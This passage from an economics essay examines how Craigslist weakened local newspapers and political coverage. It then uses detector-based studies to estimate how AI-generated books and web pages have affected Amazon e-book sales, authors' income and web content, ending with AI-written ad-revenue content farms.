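The comparison would mislead if Craigslist had favoured towns where newspapers were already failing. It opened earlier in populous, well-connected counties, but once the economists accounted for both factors, the opening date was unrelated to a paper's circulation, its staff or whether it had a classifieds manager. Before Craigslist arrived, job numbers at the papers it would affect had been moving in step with those elsewhere. Newmark was also not chasing profit, and eBay, which owned a stake in Craigslist, took him to court over it.

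| After Craigslist arrived | Change where papers relied on classifieds, relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|
| All listed jobs | −14% |
| News executives and editors | −9% |
| Editors with political or local titles | −24% |
| Sports editors | no clear change |
| Articles naming the state's members of Congress and candidates | about −30% |
| Newspaper circulation per resident | −4% |
| Split-ticket voting | −13% |
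| Chance of an "extreme" candidate in a House election | +7 percentage points |

### Fewer editors, fewer readers

The yearbooks list mostly managers and editors, so these figures do not count every reporter. The number of pages per issue did not change, so the remaining staff must each have had more space to fill. Papers mentioned the president and party leaders as often as before. Djourelova and colleagues attribute this to wire services, agencies that sell the same national story to hundreds of papers. These agencies were unlikely to cover a district's own representative for the local paper.

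Political coverage did shrink, but the evidence is a little less clear than the table suggests, and the 30 percent figure is probably the top of the range. The count of "political" editors includes anyone with "city" or "local" in the job title. Djourelova and colleagues also ran a topic model, which sorts articles by the words that tend to occur together, on two million articles. At papers that relied on classifieds, the weight of stories about the president, Congress and foreign affairs fell by about a tenth. The weight of stories about councils, mayors and school boards fell by about 5 percent, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. The published version of the study also has a smaller effect on mentions of local candidates for Congress. *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization* (Butts, 2025) gives it as 12 percent on average.

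Readers might have left because the ads had gone or because the news had become thinner. To find out which, the economists used a large consumer survey from 1999 to 2001 to identify the kinds of people who read the general news and the kinds who read the classifieds. Readership later fell mostly among likely news readers, while likely classifieds readers were no quicker to leave than anyone else. Unlike Seamans and Zhu, the economists found no rise in subscription prices. They covered a longer period and used each paper's reliance on classifieds from before Craigslist arrived. Thinner news is therefore the better explanation. In the surveys and browsing records, they detected no move by former readers to national papers, radio, television or news websites.

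The effects on voting are the most striking part of the study and also the least certain. The economists found no clear change in turnout. They measured split-ticket voting by the gap between a county's Republican share in the presidential race and its share in races for Congress. The gap shrank, as one would expect if voters knew less about their local candidates and relied on party labels. The economists counted candidates as "extreme" if their donors placed them outside the middle half of all House candidates in 2000. This definition is broad, and about three-quarters of House elections already had such a candidate. The rise of 7 points could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 13. The direction of the effect fits the rest of the evidence, but papers that relied on classifieds lost only about three listed jobs each, one of them a news executive's or editor's, which seems a small loss to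 cause a large change in who gets elected.

### Why newspapers could not simply charge for the news

Losing the classifieds would have mattered less if newspapers could have sold their reporting at a price that covered its cost. But a newspaper cannot own the facts it pays to discover, so a rival can publish the same story as soon as it appears. Residents who never buy the paper also benefit when a reporter's presence keeps the council honest.

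In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) measured how often that last problem arises. They collected all 2.5 million documents that the main French news outlets put online in 2013, including dispatches from the news agency Agence France-Presse. One program grouped the documents into about 25,000 news stories and identified who published each story first. Another compared each article with everything already published on the story and marked passages that matched word for word.

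On average, a story appeared at a second outlet 169 minutes after the first published it, but in a quarter of cases it took less than four minutes. Only 32.6 percent of the text was original, and the rest was copied. Much of the copying was legitimate, because outlets pay agencies for the right to reprint their dispatches. Excluding agency text, an average of 16 percent of an article came from a competitor, and only 3.4 percent of articles that copied from a competitor named it. The actual amount of copying was higher, because the program missed passages that journalists had reworded.

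Original reporting still attracted readers despite the copying. Cagé and colleagues compared articles on the same story, adjusting for the outlet and the date. An article whose proportion of original text was 50 percentage points higher got about 40 percent more Facebook shares and 17 percent more tweets. They lacked reader counts for most articles, so they estimated readership from Facebook shares, partly using *Le Monde* data on shares and views. By these estimates, original text made up a third of online news text but drew between 45 and 61 percent of the reading. Most French readers used several news sites and could move to the one with the fuller account. Copies also usually reproduced only part of the original article, about 9 percent on average.

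A $460 story earning $10 per thousand visits would need about 141,000 readers across all outlets to pay for itself if its publisher kept only a third of them, or between 75,000 and 101,000 if it kept 45 to 61 percent. Few stories about a town of 20,000 people could draw that many. Part of the reward may come later, when readers return to an outlet they have learned to trust. Cagé and colleagues found some signs of this, but their main estimate covers only the short run. They also found that the reward was smaller for outlets that competitors copied most.

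### How much of the decline was Craigslist's doing

Craigslist made local newspapers smaller and less useful, but it alone does not seem to have closed many of them. Djourelova and colleagues found that it had no effect on the number of newspapers in a county. Their study therefore supports a narrower claim than the common view that the internet, or Craigslist in particular, killed local news.

Poynter (2010), the journalism institute, reported that newspapers' classified income fell from $19.6 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in 2009. Seamans and Zhu's $5 billion estimate, spread over eight years, is about $625 million a year, a small part of that fall. Newspapers also lost ads to sites such as eBay and the jobs board Monster, and to the recession. Recruitment advertising fell by nearly two-thirds between 2008 and 2009. Job ads might have returned when the economy recovered, but by then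 employers had cheaper places to advertise.

The 6 and 14 percent measure what Craigslist added, not how much online advertising as a whole hurt newspapers. Monster, eBay and Google reached every American town at about the same time, and the constant for each year removes such shared shocks from the comparison. Butts describes Craigslist and the later growth of advertising on Google and Facebook as combining in a "doom loop" of shrinking income, staff and readership.

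Some of the decline began long before Craigslist. In a Poynter interview quoted in Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?*, Newmark accepts that Craigslist "had an effect" but says newspapers had been losing readers to television since the 1960s. He has an interest in that view, but research cited by Djourelova and colleagues also found that commercial television hurt American newspapers and reduced their coverage of local politics. Ownership mattered too. *The Great Gutting of US Newspapers* recounts how Denver lost one of its two dailies after the 2008 financial crisis. The survivor, the *Denver Post*, went bankrupt in 2010, and the New York hedge fund that bought it made deep cuts. In 2018 the paper's journalists accused the owners of having "murdered" it.

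Hedge funds explain less of the recent decline. Poynter (2025), reporting on the annual survey by Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism, said that 136 papers had closed in the past year, most of them owned by small chains and independent owners. The country had lost nearly 3,500 newspapers and more than 270,000 newspaper jobs over two decades. Fortune (2025), citing the same survey, reported a fall from 7,325 papers in 2005 to 4,490. That loss of 2,835 is smaller than Poynter's total, so Fortune's figures probably leave out part of the industry, perhaps the dailies.

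Closures have since sped up. Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports nearly three a week over the past year, which would bring the total lost since 2005 to roughly 3,600. Another 26 counties lost their last local news source, the largest rise in at least five years, and 238 now have none. In southern Illinois, five counties along a 130-mile stretch have essentially no local journalism. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) counts 7.8 local journalists for every 100,000 Americans, down roughly 81 percent from about 40 in 2002.

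Entrepreneurs have opened many local news sites, often with money from charitable foundations. Fortune reported in 2025 that new sites were still opening too slowly to replace the outlets that had closed.

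## E-books on Amazon before and after language models

Newspapers suffered when a free website took their advertisers. Novelists earn most of their money from readers, so the danger for them is that readers will buy other people's books instead. Amazon's e-book shop is a good place to look for this effect because producing a book for it has become easier twice. Authors have been able to self-publish there since 2008, and to have language models do much of the writing since late 2022.

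### Self-publishing on the Kindle

By 2008 Amazon sold the Kindle e-reader and let anyone upload books for it through the service now called Kindle Direct Publishing. Authors needed no agent or editor, set their own prices, and eventually kept 70 percent of the price on most books between $2.99 and $9.99. A novel still took months or years to write, so, as with blogs, the first-copy cost had hardly fallen.

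Reimers and Waldfogel first studied this market in a 2015 article, *Storming the Gatekeepers*. Self-publishing had greatly increased the number of titles. Within a few years, self-published books made up a significant part of the market, and many became best-sellers. Literary agents had turned down Andy Weir's earlier fiction. In 2011 he put *The Martian* on the Kindle for 99 cents, and after it sold well, the New York publisher Crown bought it. A Hollywood film followed in 2015. As in recorded music, cheap distribution brought out good work that might otherwise never have reached the public.

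In the first wave, the labour of writing still discouraged many weak books before any editor saw them, because few people spend a year on a novel without some hope that it is good. Language models have largely removed that discouragement.

### Three times as many books

In the May 2026 revision of their paper on language models, Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's advanced search to count the English-language e-books released each month from 2020 to 2025 in 30 categories. Releases ran at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Part of the rise came before ChatGPT. According to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, the monthly figure had already reached about 120,000 by late 2022. The threefold rise also compares the busiest months of 2025 with a normal month in 2022. Total releases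 in 2025 were 2.4 times those in 2022.

The economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through the Pangram detector to find out how many contained AI text. The share with AI text was close to zero through 2022, reached 30 percent during 2023 and 45 percent during 2024, and passed 60 percent during 2025. Multiplying each year's average share by its number of releases gives an estimate of how many books contained AI text, and subtracting that from total releases gives the number without it.

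| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New e-books | 1.29m | 1.76m | 1.84m | 3.08m |
| Share with AI text | near 0 | 23% | 34% | 53% |
| Books with AI text | near 0 | 0.41m | 0.62m | 1.62m |
| Other books | 1.29m | 1.35m | 1.22m | 1.45m |

The number of books without AI text barely changed, so nearly all the growth came from books with AI text. This also supports the detector's results, because the release counts alone imply a similar share. If every book above the 2022 level contained AI text, the share in 2025 would have been 58 percent, compared with the 53 percent Pangram detected.

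Growth was fastest in non-fiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, 6.9 times as many sports books and 5.3 times as many self-help books, but only 1.3 times as many literature and fiction books. Travel books also had the highest share of AI text, and comics had the lowest. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* that a separate test by Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, flagged 63 percent of more than 2,000 recent Amazon books on religion.

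At first, the surge in new books was visible only on Amazon. American copyright registrations hardly rose between 2020 and 2024, and the number of new ISBNs, the identifying numbers publishers buy for their books, fell in 2024. Many self-publishers neither register copyright nor use ISBNs. In 2025, however, the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 38.7 percent to more than 3.5 million, according to industry figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

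### How the books did with readers

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of ratings each book had received as a proxy for sales. In older data, ratings tracked estimated sales reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6 seven months after publication. A book from 2021 has had longer to collect ratings than one from 2025, so they measured how quickly books of each age were gaining ratings and projected each book's total to six years after publication.

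Books from 2023 to 2025 with AI text got 61 percent fewer ratings than books without it in the same category and month. They also sold worse by Amazon's sales ranking and averaged 4.2 stars, compared with nearly 4.5 for the others. The gap in ratings narrowed each year because books with AI text improved while the others held steady.

The projection is weakest for the newest books. By April 2026 every book more than about 40 months old had come out before ChatGPT, so the later part of each projection is based on how human-written books aged. An AI travel guide from 2025 may go out of date faster, and the method would then overstate its eventual readership.

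Averages fell, but readers choose from the better books, and the effect on those depends on rank. In categories where releases grew faster, the top 200 books each month did no better than before, but below about rank 600, a doubling of releases went with roughly 2.3 times as many ratings for the book at a given rank. This resembles the example in which the number of works grows and their average falls, so the middle ranks gain but the top ones do not. The top 200 in each of 30 categories come to 6,000 books a month, a fiftieth of all releases in late 2025, but they probably include most of the new books that people have heard of.

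### What readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel then asked how much better off readers were with all of a year's releases than with only the books that had no AI text. They used a version of the consumer surplus formula that allows for books being closer substitutes for one another than for other pastimes:

surplus ∝ ln[1 + (Σe^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

Here δ is again a book's appeal, and σ, the substitution parameter, lies between 0 and 1. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to the simpler one, in which a new book draws people from television and from other new books in proportion to how popular each is. When σ is near 1, new books take readers almost entirely from each other, so another one adds little. The economists set σ to 0.443, a value from their own earlier study of book reviews, and then tried a lower and a higher value.

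| Gain in consumer surplus from AI books | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| σ = 0.443 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 3.2% |

Readers gained under every assumption, but very little considering that the market had more than doubled. Some of the gain came from lower prices, since books with AI text cost about $8 on average and other books about $16.50.

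These estimates have changed a lot. In the first version, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that language models could eventually raise readers' surplus by a quarter to a half. They had no detector results then and compared the whole market before and after language models. In the NBER summary, the estimated gain was about 5 percent, or 10 percent at the peak rate of releases. The May revision has the figures in the table. In the abstract of the latest version, Reimers and Waldfogel say only that the gain was modest, and they have dropped the January estimate.

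The comparison also assumes that the books without AI text would have been the same if AI had never arrived. That assumption is reasonable for 2025, when many of them were already in progress or came from authors with a following. It is less safe for 2030 if writing novels without AI pays less.

### Who uses it, and whether others stopped

An AI book might sell badly because of the AI or because of its author. To separate the two, Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 books published since 2008 in eight small subcategories, such as women sleuths and US travel, and ran a subset of the recent ones through the detector. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent for authors who had published earlier. Among the latter, those whose previous books were more successful used AI less.

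In 2025, books with AI text got 78 percent fewer ratings than other books. Among books by the same author, those with AI text got 29 percent fewer, so well over half of the overall gap reflects which authors choose to use AI. The same-author gap had been 35 percent in 2023. The economists attribute the narrowing to better models rather than practice, because having published more AI books did not give authors a statistically significant advantage. Even the 29 percent may overstate how much AI text reduces a book's number of ratings, because authors could write their main series themselves and use a model for side projects.

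After adjusting for the way authors slow down over a career, established authors, whose first books came out between 2010 and 2022, published at a steady rate until mid-2023 and at a higher rate afterward. According to the abstract of the latest version, their output without AI was stable, so the extra books seem to have been produced with AI help.

Illustrators reacted differently on Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga artwork, according to *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026). People who drew characters from a franchise such as Pokémon cut their uploads more when AI images of that franchise had become more common. Two pictures of the same character are close substitutes, which may explain some of the difference. Novels also take much longer to produce, so a novelist discouraged in 2025 might still have had finished manuscripts to publish.

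Publishing as many books as before says nothing about income, and ratings are a poor guide to money.

### What the novels earned

One of the five biggest publishers gave Chakrabarty and colleagues daily data on prices and copies sold for about 500,000 e-books, which account for about 95 percent of Amazon's e-book sales. They randomly sampled self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles that had never ranked better than 1.5 millionth, and ended up with 14,419 novels. They ran each novel's full text through the AI-text detector Pangram and compared sales over a launch window, from the first pre-order to 90 days after release.

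| Share of text flagged as AI | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Top 5% of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

A novel with more than a quarter AI text earned about half as much as one with none. The middle group, with some AI text but no more than a quarter, is hard to interpret because a single flagged passage is enough to put a book there, and the detector is more likely to flag a passage wrongly somewhere in a long novel. The cut-off for the group with the most AI text matters less. Raising it to 50 percent leaves that group with 15 percent of titles and 7.1 percent of revenue.

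Those shares are averages across three years of rapid change. Novels with over 25 percent AI text accounted for almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about a fifth by the second quarter of 2026. They also took a growing share of the top 25 places in each genre. Those top 25 lists include only sampled novels, though, so a book that is 25th among a few thousand of them may be far lower on Amazon's own chart.

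### The trouble with counting from January 2023

According to the study's most quoted figures, the catalogue grew 38.3-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026. The number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by 54 percent, which looks like large-scale dilution.

But the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so its first quarter includes only that quarter's new books. In an unchanging market without AI, a thousand novels might come out every quarter, each earning $100 in its first quarter, $40 in the second, $20 in the third and $10 in every quarter after that. A sample starting in January 2023 would have 1,000 titles earning $100 each in its first quarter. Three years later, in the thirteenth quarter, it would have 13,000 titles earning $260,000 in total, or $20 each.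 The catalogue would have grown 13-fold and revenue 2.6-fold, while revenue per title would have fallen by 80 percent.

The real catalogue would also have grown 13-fold if releases had held steady, which leaves a factor of about three for growth in releases. The 54 percent is harder to split because it depends on how fast each book's sales fade, and because the count leaves out older novels that readers bought in 2023.

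The launch windows are better evidence because they compare the first 90 days of books released in 2023 with the first 90 days of books released in 2025. The decline is smaller in this comparison. Among novels that sold at least one copy, revenue per title was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. For novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so an influx of weak books lowering the average cannot explain the whole decline.

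Something other than competition from AI books might have lowered revenue per title. Revenue per title rose in 2024 for every group before falling, which doesn't fit well with steadily rising competition. The sample has no books from before ChatGPT, so it can't show how much launch revenue normally varies. A change in the kind of author who still writes without AI could also lower the average. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a general slump should have hit every genre, yet revenue per novel without AI text rose by 35 percent in fantasy and horror, where AI text arrived last and is least common. That is a fair reply, but it rests largely on one genre of eight, and fantasy could have done well in those years for unrelated reasons.

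They also sorted genres each month by the share of books with substantial AI text. Novels without such text held 88 percent of the top 25 places where AI was rarest and 63 percent where it was most common. Some of that drop is because AI novels made up more of the books, so they would take more of the places even if each one did no better than before.

### Kindle Unlimited

The drop was steeper in genres with many titles in Kindle Unlimited, the subscription library that pays authors from a shared fund. In those genres, novels without AI text had a smaller lead over novels with a lot of it, by 8.5 percentage points in sales and 8.4 in revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not claim that the library caused this difference between genres.

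However, there are good reasons to expect such an effect. A subscriber who tries a novel by an unknown author risks only time, while a buyer might also lose the $4.99 price, so subscribers try more books by unknown authors, including invented ones. Subscribers also tend to read a lot, often in series and familiar genres, which models can produce most readily.

Authors in the library can earn less even if they keep all their readers. In the earlier example, a $1 million fund pays for 100 million pages, or one cent a page. If subscribers read 20 million pages of AI novels in addition to those, the rate drops to 0.83 cents, and a novelist whose readers read as much as before earns 17 percent less. Only a larger fund would prevent this, and Amazon decides its size.

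On October 22, 2026, Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ and added audiobooks for American subscribers. Authors earn money for each page listened to, from the same fund as pages read (Caron 2026, *Kindle+ for Authors*), so those without an audiobook now share the fund with those who have one. Caron, who coaches self-published authors, rates the change neutral to good for authors who take part. Some of the authors Caron coaches were already earning noticeable amounts from it in November.

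### Readers gain while authors lose

The two studies seem to disagree, with one reporting a benefit to readers and the other a loss to authors. In fact the first study's own formula implies both. If AI books take a share u of all the reading that goes to a year's new books, readers' gain is approximately

(1/(1 − u))^(1−σ) − 1

as long as new books are a small part of what people could be doing. For 2025, a share of 11.8 percent reproduces all three of Reimers and Waldfogel's estimates almost exactly. That is remarkably close to the 12.1 percent of copies that Chakrabarty and colleagues found for novels with a lot of AI text, although one share covers every kind of e-book in one year and the other covers only fiction, over three years.

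Suppose that without AI people would have bought 1,000 copies of a year's new books. With σ at 0.443, AI books raise the total to about 1,072 and make up 11.8 percent of it, or roughly 126 copies. Readers are 7 percent better off, but the other books sell only 946 copies, so authors who don't use AI lose about 5 percent of their sales. These authors lose 3 percent with the lower value of σ and 9 percent with the higher one. The value of σ mostly determines how much AI books add to reading and how much they replace other new books, so a value that makes the readers' gain smaller also makes these authors' loss larger.

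The formula wrongly spreads that loss evenly over all other books. A thousand machine-written billionaire romances would take few sales from a history of the Hanseatic League, but could take many from a little-known romance novelist. In Rogelberg's article, Chakrabarty suggests that an unknown author's novel may no longer appear among a page's related titles because so many AI books match the same search terms. That is plausible, but the study could not test it because the sales data don't show what Amazon recommended or which authors paid for advertising.

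The two studies still differ on books without AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found their ratings roughly constant, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found their revenue down in most fiction genres. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which gives an obscure book as much weight as a popular one, and they covered every subject from law to cookery. Revenue per title depends heavily on a few big sellers and also falls when prices do. A loss of around 5 percent would also be hard to see in the ratings. Taking both studies together, human authors as a whole have probably lost a little so far, and those who write subscription-friendly genre fiction have probably lost more.

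In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case that writers brought over the use of their books to train Meta's models, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that a flood of competing machine-made works could defeat a company's fair use defence, but that these writers had not shown such a flood. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their results as evidence on that point. They also looked for borrowed language, meaning phrases of five words or more that occur in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with a lot of AI text, 38 percent in the 50 top earners with none, and 19 percent in novels that had won or been shortlisted for literary prizes. Human genre writers evidently reuse a lot of language too, and the measure does not show that a model copied from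 any particular book.

### What AI authors earn

A few of the books with a lot of AI text were commercial successes. Chakrabarty and colleagues found one that sold 80,431 copies in its first year for $643,000, and eight such books under one author name that brought in $1.7 million. Each of the 15 best earners brought in at least $220,000. These sums are estimates of what readers paid, before Amazon's cut. They may be too high, because the researchers multiplied copies by price and could not separate purchases from subscription reading, for which Amazon pays authors by the page.

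Most authors did not publish more after their first book with substantial AI text. Of the 824 whom the researchers could follow for some months afterwards, only 311 did. The researchers highlight that 287 of the 385 who went on to release more such books increased their output, but a group chosen because its members kept publishing will naturally have published a lot.

Publishing many books makes up for weak sales less easily than one might expect. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes two authors interviewed by the *New York Times*. Coral Hart published 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per book. Bill Johns had 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT, and was trying to add ten a week. Some of his books had never sold a copy. A novelist who spends a year on a book needs to sell far more than 250 copies, but 250 is a good return on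 a book that costs almost nothing to produce. That explains why the supply keeps growing although the average title sells so badly.

### Amazon's rules

Since September 2023, Amazon has required self-publishers to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. Text written by an AI tool counts as AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily. Authors who write the text themselves and use AI to polish it do not have to disclose that. Amazon does not show these disclosures to buyers.

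In November 2026 a newsletter for authors reported that Amazon had tightened its AI rule that year. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the current guidelines with 94 archived copies and found the wording on AI unchanged. Entangled Text sells AI writing software and has an interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat the check.

Because the labels are secret, readers have to rely on star ratings and reviews, which identify AI books to some degree but only after people have bought them. Public labels would let readers decide before buying, but would also tempt authors to lie, since authors don't have to prove their answers and detectors struggle with edited text. We don't know whether readers in this market would avoid labelled books. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that secrecy helps AI books sell, but say they have no data to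 show it.

Amazon has tightened its limit on book uploads, which it first set at three a day in 2023 and changed to ten a week in 2025. Since September 21, 2026, the limit has been two new titles a week in each format, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). An author can still publish two e-books a week, plus the paperback and hardback of each. Amazon said only that it wanted a positive publishing experience for all authors, but Holloway has no doubt that AI books are the reason.

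The cap stops someone like Johns from adding ten books a week from a single account, but it does little to limit the total. At two e-books a week, or 104 a year, fewer than 16,000 accounts could produce all 1.62 million AI books of 2025.

Amazon's rival Rakuten Kobo has gone much further, rejecting 45 percent of the titles that people try to upload. Holloway reports that its chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, told the book trade that this leaves staff more time for human authors. Kobo's staff are thus again deciding before publication what readers may buy, and they will sometimes reject a book that people would have liked.

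## AI-written websites

Anyone can put up a website for a few dollars a year, and no store like Amazon can limit the number of pages or reject them. Nobody keeps a catalogue of the web, so researchers estimate how much of it comes from language models by running an AI detector on pages from an archive. Most use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves billions of public pages about once a month. Their estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth to a half, mainly because the studies count different things.

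### A tenth, a third or a half

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies get visitors from search engines and chatbots. Graphite took 55,400 English articles and listicles published from January 2020 to March 2026 from Common Crawl, ran them through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks), and averaged the results. An article counted as AI if a detector attributed most of it to a model, or if GPTZero called it mixed. The AI share reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6 percent in early 2025, and it has stayed near half since. False alarms explain little of this, because the detectors flagged fewer than 2 percent of the articles published before ChatGPT.

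In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2025 about 35 percent of new websites were written by AI or with its help. The team, from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, sampled web addresses that the Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They took the oldest copy of each page and ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on its longest paragraph if that had at least 100 words. Each "website" in the study is therefore a single page. Pangram supported the study with a research grant, which the team applied for after choosing the detector.

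The lowest estimate is from the Pew Research Center. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots with Open Pangram, a free model from the same company. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent.

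Most of the web is old, which explains much of the difference between Pew's two figures. They would be consistent if a little over a quarter of the pages in the snapshot dated from after ChatGPT's release. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a publication date that software can read, according to Pew Research Center's description of its method. The 35 percent figure therefore rests on fewer than 1,500 pages, probably with a large share of articles and blog posts. Graphite's sample is narrower still, because it includes only pages with code that identifies them as articles to search engines. Companies hoping for search traffic are probably more likely both to add that code and to use AI.

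In a larger study than Pew's, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and estimated that 24 percent contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Among English pages the figure was 33 percent, three times what Pew found a month earlier in the same archive with the same detector. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector on the English pages, and used texts of known origin and pages from before 2022 to correct for both detectors' errors. They object that Pew published the uncorrected share of flagged pages.

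The choice of pages accounts for part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which left out 42 percent of the pages Common Crawl had saved. Pew describes no such minimum. If none of the pages left out contained AI text, and English pages were as likely as others to be left out, their estimate would drop from 33 percent to 19 percent. Pew also gave its detector all the text on a page, which can include menus and footers. The remaining difference must come from the detectors' cut-offs and the correction for missed text, and nobody has yet reconciled the two results. Pew's detector agreed with Pangram's commercial version on 96 percent of pages, but two detectors that flag few pages will agree on most pages even if they flag different ones. If they flagged equally many pages, the published agreement scores imply that each missed more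 than a third of the pages the other flagged.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) examined 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites to determine whether a model had written most of each site's text. They classified 20.9 percent of the sites that first appeared in early 2026 as mostly AI-written, compared with 2 percent in late 2022. The 2026 figure is a minimum, because their free detector, Binoculars, misses newer models. In September 2026 they built 67 sites with the AI tool of the website company Wix, and Binoculars recognised none of them. Pangram, a paid detector, recognised all the text they tested, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would have cost more than $100,000, compared with $300 for Binoculars.

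| Study | What it counts | Date | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | Pangram, GPTZero, Copyleaks | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | Mid-2025 | Pangram | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
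| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age with enough text | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, all languages | August 2026 | Open Pangram, Binoculars | 24% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, mostly AI | Early 2026 | Binoculars | 21% |

The studies also disagree about the trend. In Graphite's data, the AI-written share of new articles has been level since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year until January 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. If the AI share of new pages is level, the share of all pages should rise more slowly each year. For example, if a web with no AI-written pages replaced a fifth of its pages each year, and half the new ones were AI-written, the AI share would be 10 percent after one year, 18 after two and 24 after three.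 For the rise to speed up, publishers must be replacing or adding pages faster, or the growth must be happening on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as a roofer's list of services.

### Where the AI text is

The web's main domain types differ a great deal, and here the two large studies agree on the order, though not the level.

| Type of address | Pew, English pages, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
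|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Pew found five flagged pages among 669 from American government sites. The same detector had flagged 0.4 percent of such pages in early 2021, so Pew's result shows hardly any AI use. Visokay and colleagues did find a rise of 4 to 5 percentage points on .edu and .gov sites since late 2021, compared with 27 points on .com sites. Language, page length and popularity explain only a small part of the gap. Organisations with a reputation to protect may be more careful, and they rarely try to earn advertising money from each additional page.

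Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those are. The top group had fewer than a thousand sites, including WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and 11.6 percent of their pages had AI text. Among the 90 percent of sites with the lowest scores, 27.5 percent of pages did. The bottom 99 percent of sites, many of them small businesses and clubs, accounted for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since 2021. Most AI text has therefore gone to sites with few links, and as with the blogs of 2003, such sites usually have few readers.

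### How a content farm earns

Many of these little-known sites are not meant to deceive anyone. A study by He and Govindan found that the sites with mostly AI-written text included those of plumbers, heating contractors and clinics, which earn money from customers. But 80 percent of the AI sites had a clear financial purpose, compared with 60 percent of the others, and a minority were content farms.

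Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, found more than 200 sites that posed as independent lifestyle blogs but shared the same owner's system. All three work at DoubleVerify, a company that sells advertisers tools for avoiding such sites. The operators had left their instructions to the AI models in the sites' code. One was to write a slideshow to fit a given title, with the most shocking slides first and 50 to 70 emotional words on each. Another was to make pictures that looked like casual phone photos.

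An AI-written page earns nothing until someone visits. Operators can try to rank in search results, get chatbots to cite them, advertise on other sites or buy a web address that already has visitors. According to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026), many of the operation's addresses had belonged to real sites whose owners let the registration lapse, and one was tied to a financial blogger who had died.

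In programmatic advertising, automated auctions fill the ad slots as a page loads, and brands often don't know where their banners appear. Each slide on these pages could hold eight banners, which changed every few seconds. The longest articles had 56 slides, so a visitor who clicked through to the end would have seen at least 448 ads.

Each slide cost the operators 4 cents, so the longest article cost $2.24. DoubleVerify didn't publish what the banners sold for, but it has estimated the income of a similar business. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that use ads for AI companions to lure people to pages full of ads. Together the networks drew just over 2 million visits a month in early 2026, and DoubleVerify thought that one network could earn in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. If one network earned $200,000 and had all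 24 million of the year's visits, it would make about $8 per thousand visits, or more if it had fewer visits.

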